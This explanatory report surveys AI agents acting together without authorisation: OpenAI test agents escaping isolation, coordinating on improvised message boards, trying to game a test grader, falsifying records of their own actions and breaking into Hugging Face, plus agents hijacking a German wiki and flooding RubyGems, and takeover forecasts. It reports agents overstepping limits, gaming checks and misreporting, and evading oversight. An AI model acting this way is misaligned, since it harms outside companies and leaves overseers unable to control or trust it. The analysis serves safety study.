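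The experiments also left out most of what would make coordination difficult in a takeover. No real patient depended on the sepsis program, and Eichhorn's agents could post for free and had no reason to mislead each other. Nearly all the groups consisted of copies of one model, and nobody was trying to break them up. Larger and more realistic tests would be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each, with Opus 5 agents that could message each other, meant processing about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). None of those teams had more than 52 agents.

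## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found one another on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the laboratory experiments had put another company's servers at risk.

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report. The other came from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' messages and records. The accounts agree on most of the facts but are not fully independent, because the outside investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on their findings.

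### The test and the message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a secret text, called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out safeguards it uses in its products, including the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

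Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 (IM1), and METR calls it HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in size and available to the public.

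The agents got past their isolation and reached each other and the internet. Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. Most of the agents in the test never took part, and those that did usually had a task they could not solve.

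### An attack that gained nothing

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and the attack on Hugging Face earned them no marks.

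The agents chose Hugging Face because they hoped its servers would hold clues about the grader. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) quotes the outside investigators, who call this the main reason for the attack, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. The investigators had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The models found that 97 agents showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the primary motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. In either case the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help.

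On the morning of 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials (14, by OpenAI's count) that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands there. OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, some only briefly.

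The speed came mostly from sharing, as in the invented example of 1,200 agents searching for a flaw.

### The damage and how people found out

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live services, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. During the attack, the agents also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files using somebody's account at another online service.

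The agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the tool that monitors OpenAI's network for intruders. OpenAI says the agents did not affect any customer data.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous AI system had broken in, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. From this, the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the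 same attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw this and saw an agent using the message board |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
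| 4–7 July | Their activity crashed the service | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | They set up new message boards | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it |
| 13–19 July | They broke further into OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | They gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests, made the connection and told the public |

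OpenAI therefore had three chances to investigate properly before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Someone at the company had seen the board in May, so poor communication between people was part of the failure.

### Why the agents behaved this way

The tasks themselves were the most obvious cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and ExploitGym's creators suspected that an even larger share was impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives

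(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An agent that honestly gave up would have failed, while one that kept looking for another way might still pass.

OpenAI had also trained IM1 to be unusually persistent. The more reasoning an agent was allowed to do, the more likely it was to end up on the message board, and some agents in the test could do far more than OpenAI's products permit. Training had sometimes rewarded persistence when it should not have. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to IM1.

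OpenAI also trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to situations where the tool was missing. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and OpenAI agents used a public wiki in the same way in a separate incident. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it relies on trends the company spotted afterwards. Training a similar model without the cooperation exercises would be a better test.

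Once on the board, agents adopted each other's goals. One had reasoned that its instructions did not permit harm to Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the post as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had authorised anything. Others treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to act. METR quotes one that recognised the attack as out of scope, noted that its task was impossible and that others were attacking, and concluded, "We should continue."

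Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the attack. An agent with a solvable task had little reason to look for help, and an agent with a small budget often used it up before finding the board. This combination is therefore less likely to recur, but long-running agents, training in teamwork and faulty test questions are all common in AI development.

### How the agents worked together

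About ten hours after the board appeared, the agent that had started it met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent shared its notes, and the second became the main organiser of the cheating effort. METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on something that originated with the second agent.

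Other agents took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face. They assigned their peers to "lanes", such as searching for credentials or exploring a particular set of servers. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

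Some experiments could crash an agent's computer or ruin its chance of finishing its task. The organisers looked for volunteers with little budget left, and one volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath". Another agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in when a peer pressed it to keep its word. METR is not certain that the agent ran the experiment. In an early case, an agent announced a risky test and never posted again, and other agents then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

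Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they seem. The volunteers often believed that the grader would disqualify them for having seen the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. One with a very large budget left judged its own prospects "maybe already near zero". But others spent effort on experiments whose results would arrive only after they had finished, too late to help them. METR noticed hardly any agents trying to free-ride on the group's work.

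The ExploitGym agents cooperated much more closely than the agents in *Worse Together*, who each served a different user. The ExploitGym agents also had separate tasks, but one method of fooling the grader would have helped all of them, and they were not competing for a fixed number of passes. IM1's training in teamwork probably also made cooperation more likely.

The group was still badly organised in many ways. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and carried on. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

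METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, even with much more time, partly because some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them. But the group never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. When another agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, and the agent that vetoed the email had found the way into Hugging Face's files.

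No agent told a person what was happening. METR searched all of its records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. This counts against Drexler's argument that one defector can ruin a plot. However, the agents had no obvious way to contact anyone, and one noted that there was no user to notify. No one yet knows whether some of them would have used a reporting channel, but developers could find out with little effort.

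### A warning shot or carelessness

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It believes capable agents can now get around technical barriers, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things nobody told them to do. The technical report describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, but also as an outlier that required an unlikely combination of events.

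Others see the attack as a more ordinary failure. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that it was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, who had criticised the sandboxes as lax, said that the agents communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other".

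OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Its staff missed warnings for weeks, and they restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

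In OpenAI's defence, the agents exploited several flaws that the software's makers did not know about, so installing every available update would not have stopped them. Carelessness explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them attacked a company that many of them had recognised as off limits. Misra's point about training does more to explain the attack, but OpenAI had not meant to reward communication outside its official tool, and according to the task instructions, any route other than the specified flaw would fail. Misra's explanation is therefore compatible with OpenAI's warning, because training can produce misaligned behaviour.

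In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea that agents plot. He argues that an agent left unsupervised for thousands of steps will drift away from its original instruction. He wants companies to stop running experiments like this and suggests cybersecurity tools in which a person talks to the model and decides what to do.

Newport at first also explained the "swarm" as a way of managing long prompts, in which one agent hands parts of its job to helpers. Readers objected that these agents had separate tasks and had found each other without being told to. Newport issued a correction on 1 September, writing that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent agents, each with few or no helpers of its own. Newport also cited other commentators' view that the model's training in cooperation made the messages "somewhat expected".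 The concession is important because nobody had designed this group, unlike a product in which helpers report to one agent.

Readers also disputed the idea of drift. The agents had a few technical goals and pursued them for days, changing their methods when something failed. On this point the evidence supports the readers, although Newport is right that the agents ended up a long way from the original task. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

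### What written reasoning can reveal

Much of what OpenAI and METR say about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting. Newport gives two reasons to distrust this text. Studies have found that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Models are also trained on many stories about AI running amok, and tend to write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AI. Newport concludes that quoting dramatic excerpts as signs of malicious intent "borders on research malpractice".

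The objection is fair for excerpts about excitement, guilt or loyalty to the "collective". It is weaker against the main findings, which the agents' actions support. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages, carried out assignments from other agents and entered Hugging Face's servers, and none of this depends on what they wrote in their reasoning. They also built tools for falsifying the records of their own actions, which would have been pointless unless they assumed the grader would read those records.

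One reader replied to Newport that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful if it leads to testable predictions. If the mistaken belief about the grader caused the attack, agents that know the grader only checks the flag should submit it and stop. OpenAI could rerun the test in a sealed environment with only that fact added to the instructions.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, goes much further than METR. Morris argues that the agents formed a "tribe", with norms, sacrifices for the group and institutions that outlasted individual members, and that they were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. The comparison fits the handover of notes and the HOLD and VETO rules quite well. But neither investigation offers evidence of consciousness, and a model trained on human writing and teamwork exercises could reproduce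 the habits of a human team without any tribal instinct.

The outside investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents to read them and checked what they could. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that the agents made mistakes, often sided with the agent they were reading about, and may have made the cooperation sound more impressive than it was. They also could not rule out that the agents reading the records had lied.

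The records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, by METR's estimate. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but a better one would have been harder to spot. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many quotations are paraphrases. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

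Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether its safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The only detailed evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which outsiders would need to repeat the test.

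### How close it came to a takeover

The attack is closest in control, duration and reversibility to a botnet that defenders clean up. The agents controlled a few dozen servers for about two days, and then Hugging Face regained control of the servers. The attack is more informative when compared with the five premises of the takeover argument: access, a shared goal, unnoticed coordination, growing resources and survival.

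The agents obtained most of their access themselves. OpenAI had given them no internet connection and no rights on anyone else's computers, but within a week they had administrator-level access at Hugging Face. The company distributes models and data to many people, so an intruder that tampered with those models or data could have done damage far beyond the company.

The agents also shared a petty goal that conflicted with what people wanted. They wanted to pass a test, and the goal would have had no purpose once they finished. Neither account suggests that they were seeking control over people. More worryingly, even this goal led some agents to stop working on their own tasks and collect access and credentials they had no clear use for, because these might be useful to the group later. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR had sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure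 or credentials.

The attack fits the premise that agents could coordinate unnoticed, at least by OpenAI, which learned of it a week after it had ended. Yet the agents did little to hide from people. They often wrote about evading automatic security checks but very rarely about evading human detection, and their messages were on an internal service where OpenAI's staff could have read them. The case shows that a large group of agents can go unnoticed when nobody is looking, but it is much weaker evidence that agents could hide from people who were watching for them.

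By working together, the models gained credentials, private code and access to other companies' computers. They did not gain money or human helpers. Their commands ran on the servers they had taken over, but the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so they never stopped depending on it.

That dependence is the main reason the premise about survival failed. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents' control shut them down, but does not know what. The attack then faded, although nobody had been trying to stop it. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents a day later, one of them mistook the error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

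Neither account describes the agents trying to copy their model to other machines. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best current models need massive data centres, so very few computers elsewhere could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, worries that an agent could get around this by renting computing power from a cloud company, beyond its developer's reach.

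The agents' way of working did survive. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July without grasping its importance, and two days later new agents had built another. They ran on a model that had received part of its training while the first board existed. On 19 July, agents on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the same internal service. Switching off the agents had been easy, but OpenAI also had to lock away the models that had learned the behaviour and rebuild the systems where the agents had left their tools.

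## Other recorded cases of AI agents acting together

OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as an outlier. No other known case of agents acting on their own caused comparable damage. But before that test, agents had written to each other in places they were not supposed to use. Starting in September 2026, outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents to a German wiki, a code-sharing service and at least ten other websites.

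### The German programmers' wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, into a message board. The wiki was about 25 years old and had few users left. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They drew on a report by researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale.

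The agents apparently had to search the web to answer questions on subjects such as construction wages in the United States. OpenAI seems to have meant them to read web pages but not write on them. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), agents that received a question early sometimes posted the answer, and others that received it later used that answer. They also swapped advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

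News reports of the incident give totals from 15,000 to 18,000 messages. The higher figure is the researchers' count of all the agents' posts they found, most of them on DseWiki. Reuters' "more than 15,000" seems to cover only edits on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the posts carried 3,700 different names that the agents had given themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several agents can pick the same one.

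The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, on DseWiki. Heavy use began on 16 June. The wiki's moderator, who had noticed the first odd posts two weeks earlier, spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). The agents worked out that the moderator was deleting in alphabetical order and made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1–2 July. The programmer Simon Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

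It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Its staff appear to have visited the wiki just before the activity stopped, and *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company knew before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' sources said only that officials had learned of the incident weeks before September. Both accounts could be true if the employees who saw the wiki did not tell the company's leaders, which is roughly what happened with the message board inside OpenAI.

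On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to "several internet sites". The company said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment already described in its research publications, and accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprinted the statement in full. The explanation is reasonable for researchers, who had been told about this type of behaviour, but it doesn't help the people who run the websites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters several days later that OpenAI had still not been in touch.

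The harm was small, but the incident weakens the explanation that the agents in the Hugging Face attack hacked because OpenAI had set them a hacking test. The wiki agents had harmless questions to answer and still looked for ways around their restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who made this point to Reuters, also considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description.

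### More websites, and a flood of packages

After the wiki story came out, volunteers searched the web for the same phrases, usernames and obscure questions. Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported the results of six separate investigations in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One investigator found at least 10 more sites, another found 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23 credible finds. Reuters could not verify each one. The sites included old wikis, pages for storing text, and link-shortening services at two universities. Reuters called the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking, and OpenAI said it had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale.

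Most of these finds fit the word "spam". For example, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki received about 30 edits in two months. But *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) also describes agents collecting access keys that people had left exposed online and using them to download crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were public, but the agents used other people's credentials without permission, as the Hugging Face attackers would do two months later with worse results.

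The most disruptive of these cases happened before the wiki became busy. It involved RubyGems, a public library of packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for the programming language Ruby. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, but it isn't known whether they succeeded.

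Security companies were puzzled at the time, because the packages collected publicly available documents from British local councils. A criminal would have little reason to do that, but it makes sense for an agent with a research question and a restricted connection. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. In one, an agent had labelled its code a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough.

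Names are easy to fake, and Willison (2026) finds the packages' close resemblance to the wiki agents' work more convincing. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possible reasons, both bad: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after Hugging Face, or it found the attack and decided to keep quiet.

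In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on its own search for activity by OpenAI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) lists unapproved edits, nearly all tests on pages ordinary readers don't see, and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

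These cases are not equally good evidence that agents worked together.

| Case | Basis for linking it to OpenAI | Sign that agents cooperated | Worst known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | OpenAI's confirmation | Thousands of messages, with answers that other agents used | Tens of hours of cleaning up |
| Further websites | Matching text and names; OpenAI confirmed "several" sites | Shared answers and links on some sites | Unwanted edits and use of exposed keys |
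| RubyGems | Package names and similarity to the wiki agents' work | Many similar packages within two days | Four days without new users, and possibly stolen keys |
| Wikimedia | The foundation's own investigation | Little, since most edits were tests | Possibly part of an outage |

Copies of one model often produce similar work independently, so similar packages are weak evidence of cooperation. The messages on DseWiki are much stronger evidence because they show agents using what others had written.

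OpenAI has since published some cases itself. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the first six, two of which involved several agents. In one, agents used an internal store of software as a message board, and one agent concluded from the others' notes that its task was impossible. This may be the same board that preceded the Hugging Face attack. In the other, agents had been told to work only with local files but could not open each other's, so they uploaded their files to public websites. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that a group of mathematics agents at Google DeepMind began to cheat.

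### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents had registered within three days. Moltbook gave them no particular task, unlike the OpenAI agents, which had tasks to finish and used whatever website they could reach. Each agent on Moltbook has a human owner, who sets it up and can tell it what to write.

The posts covered consciousness, cryptocurrency, religion and how to write popular posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent, normally used to track Islamic prayer times, that answered another agent's reflections from an Islamic perspective. Some posts resembled the beginnings of a society. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, tracked 27,269 agents for nine days and found forms of government, economies and tribal identities. It also found more than 25,000 leaked credentials,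 and cryptocurrency schemes that involved 55% of all posts.

But the agents hardly talked to each other. Among 1.3 million posts from the first six weeks, 91% of the agents that started a discussion never returned to it, and in 86% of conversations no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on social networks for people. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also found a sparse network in which a few hubs received most of the attention. A team from universities in Maryland and Abu Dhabi concluded that the agents never learned from each other, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. If an agent writes a constitution and no other agent follows it, the constitution is only a text about government, which a language model can write without a network.

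People also wrote or steered an unknown share of it. In one dataset, four accounts produced 32% of all comments, at intervals so regular that someone had almost certainly automated them together. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that one person could easily control many agents at once. Human influence fades as a conversation goes on. One estimate is that it halves with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, which would leave about an eighth after two steps. Most conversations never got that far, so the striking opening posts that people shared elsewhere are also the most likely to have had human help.

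Moltbook is decent evidence that large numbers and a shared forum are not enough to make agents cooperate. Zenity Labs looked for large-scale collaboration there without human direction and found none. The wiki agents, by contrast, had the same questions and could gain from each other's answers. The comparison is imperfect because the Moltbook agents ran on older models and many probably had little time or money to spend on conversation.

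In another, less reassuring result, Zenity Labs researchers posted harmless requests on Moltbook, and strangers' agents around the world read them and carried them out. A network whose agents cooperate poorly can still spread instructions from anyone who wants to use it.

### Groups of agents that people direct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used groups of its Claude agents to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The agents sometimes exaggerated their findings, for instance presenting public information as a secret they had uncovered, so the hackers had to check their results.

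In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI engineer Dalton predicted that attackers would soon deliberately deploy "offensive agent collectives", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By September, researchers at Google and Anthropic were describing such collectives in use.

These cases differ from the wiki and Hugging Face because people set the agents' goal and could call off the attack. They are good evidence that groups of agents can gain access to valuable systems, but little evidence about whether agents would adopt a goal of their own. They do make it more plausible that a criminal could release a swarm of agents that continues after the criminal has lost interest or control.

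A single agent can also look like a group. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, one agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer would have seen what looked like several people agreeing with each other. Investigators who have only usernames could also mistake one agent for a group.

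### Why the incidents are hard to count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it with AI. Counting incidents from its entries can give wrong results, because it lists the DseWiki incident three times, twice with the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly puts the incident in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) wrongly has it starting in May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

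For the same reason, nobody can show from such counts that July 2026 set a record for AI incidents. July had the most serious known case of agents acting together, but not necessarily the most cases. The flood of RubyGems packages came in May, and most of the posts on DseWiki date from June. Counting by publication date would instead favour September, when journalists and volunteers found out about both.

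The number of recorded cases can rise steeply just because more people are looking. Between 4 and 9 September, the number of websites publicly linked to the wiki agents rose from a handful to as many as 23, although the agents had left their messages there months earlier. People searched for phrases from DseWiki and names containing "OpenAI" or "oai", and Wikimedia's investigation concentrated on OpenAI's agents. Agents from another company that gave themselves neutral names could easily have escaped notice, so the long list of OpenAI cases is weak evidence that its agents behave worse than others.

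Companies decide most of what the public hears about such incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, promises regular reports, but it is voluntary and lets the company leave cases out. Independent investigators also depend on the companies' goodwill. Redwood Research notes that the outside review of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the earlier incidents from training.

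Outsiders who find a case on their own usually lack the records that would explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator needs, including logs of the agent's activity, its written reasoning and details of the tools it could use. Reporting systems that rely on public information contain almost none of this. For example, Kitts and colleagues could read the packages that agents had uploaded to RubyGems but not the agents' reasoning, so they could not say why the agents had chosen that method.

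Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents misbehave, because outsiders don't know how many agents were running. Suppose that each of the 3,700 names on DseWiki belonged to a different agent. If OpenAI had given 100,000 agents such tasks, 3.7% of them would have joined in. If it had run ten million, the share would have been 0.037%. The higher share would suggest that this behavior is common, while the lower would suggest a rare accident that becomes likely only because companies run so many agents. OpenAI's own reports have the same gap. One describes 27 notes in which a model in training told itself not to be subservient to people. OpenAI considered such notes relatively infrequent, but readers can't calculate a rate without the number of runs.

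## Forecasts and whether AI agents could take over the internet

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The swarm in this forecast is about as misaligned as the Hugging Face agents but more capable. Amodei called the forecast a worry and gave no probability. The forecast is about what a swarm could do, so it might be right even if no swarm ever tries.

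Amodei bases his forecast on the pace of AI progress and on the attack. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He learned from the attack that hundreds of agents could turn on a target nobody had given them. He also mentions similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. He uses the forecast to argue for slowing AI development.

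In the essay, Amodei leaves out most of the technical details, including how the swarm would get into so many different machines, what hardware it would run on, what share of the internet counts as "entire", and how long a botnet has to last to count as persistent.

The forecast's deadline falls between mid-March and mid-September 2027. If no such botnet exists by then, Amodei could still have been right, since companies might have kept a capable swarm contained. Researchers could test the claim more fairly by releasing a swarm into a sealed copy of many different networks while a team of defenders tries to stop it.

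### The variety of the internet

Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. The history of worms supports this, since each flaw exposes only the machines that have it.

An attacker that keeps finding new flaws can add those groups of machines together. Suppose, as an invented example, that each flaw exposes a random 2% of all devices. After n flaws, the share of devices exposed is

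1 − 0.98ⁿ.

Twenty flaws would expose 33% of devices, and a hundred would expose 87%. The last few per cent would take the most work, so Dhamani is probably right about the word "entire". But a third of all devices would be far more than any known botnet has held. It is less clear whether agents could find twenty such flaws, since few flaws let an attacker take over a device remotely without its owner doing anything.

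Popular software also reduces the protection that comes from people using different software. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the security firm Calif built with the help of AI models. It could use a flaw in a single messaging app, WeChat, to hijack accounts, read private messages and spread to victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", because agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which reached less than 1% of Windows computers, shows that damage on this scale is realistic. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. Both are describing damage, which is easier to achieve than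 control. An intruder inside a major supplier could get closer to Amodei's botnet by sending every customer an update that gave the intruder control. The supplier could then reverse this with another update if it still controlled its update system.

### The memory that a strong model needs

A rough calculation shows how far Thickstun is right that few computers outside large data centres could host the best models. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a computer has to hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed is

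number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each needs about 1,000 GB of memory. A server with eight 80 GB chips holds 640 GB, so the model needs at least 13 chips, spread over two servers. It also needs memory for the text it is working on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. A model that size would need at least 63 chips, spread over eight servers.

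These limits are somewhat flexible. If engineers store each parameter in half a byte, which loses some accuracy, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to 500 GB and fits on one server. A server with eight of the newer 141 GB chips has 1,128 GB, just enough to hold the model without compression. Thickstun is therefore right about laptops, phones and ordinary office servers. But Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, and every million of the 80 GB kind could hold about 77,000 copies of such a model. The obstacle is that these chips are in guarded buildings and someone pays for every hour they run.

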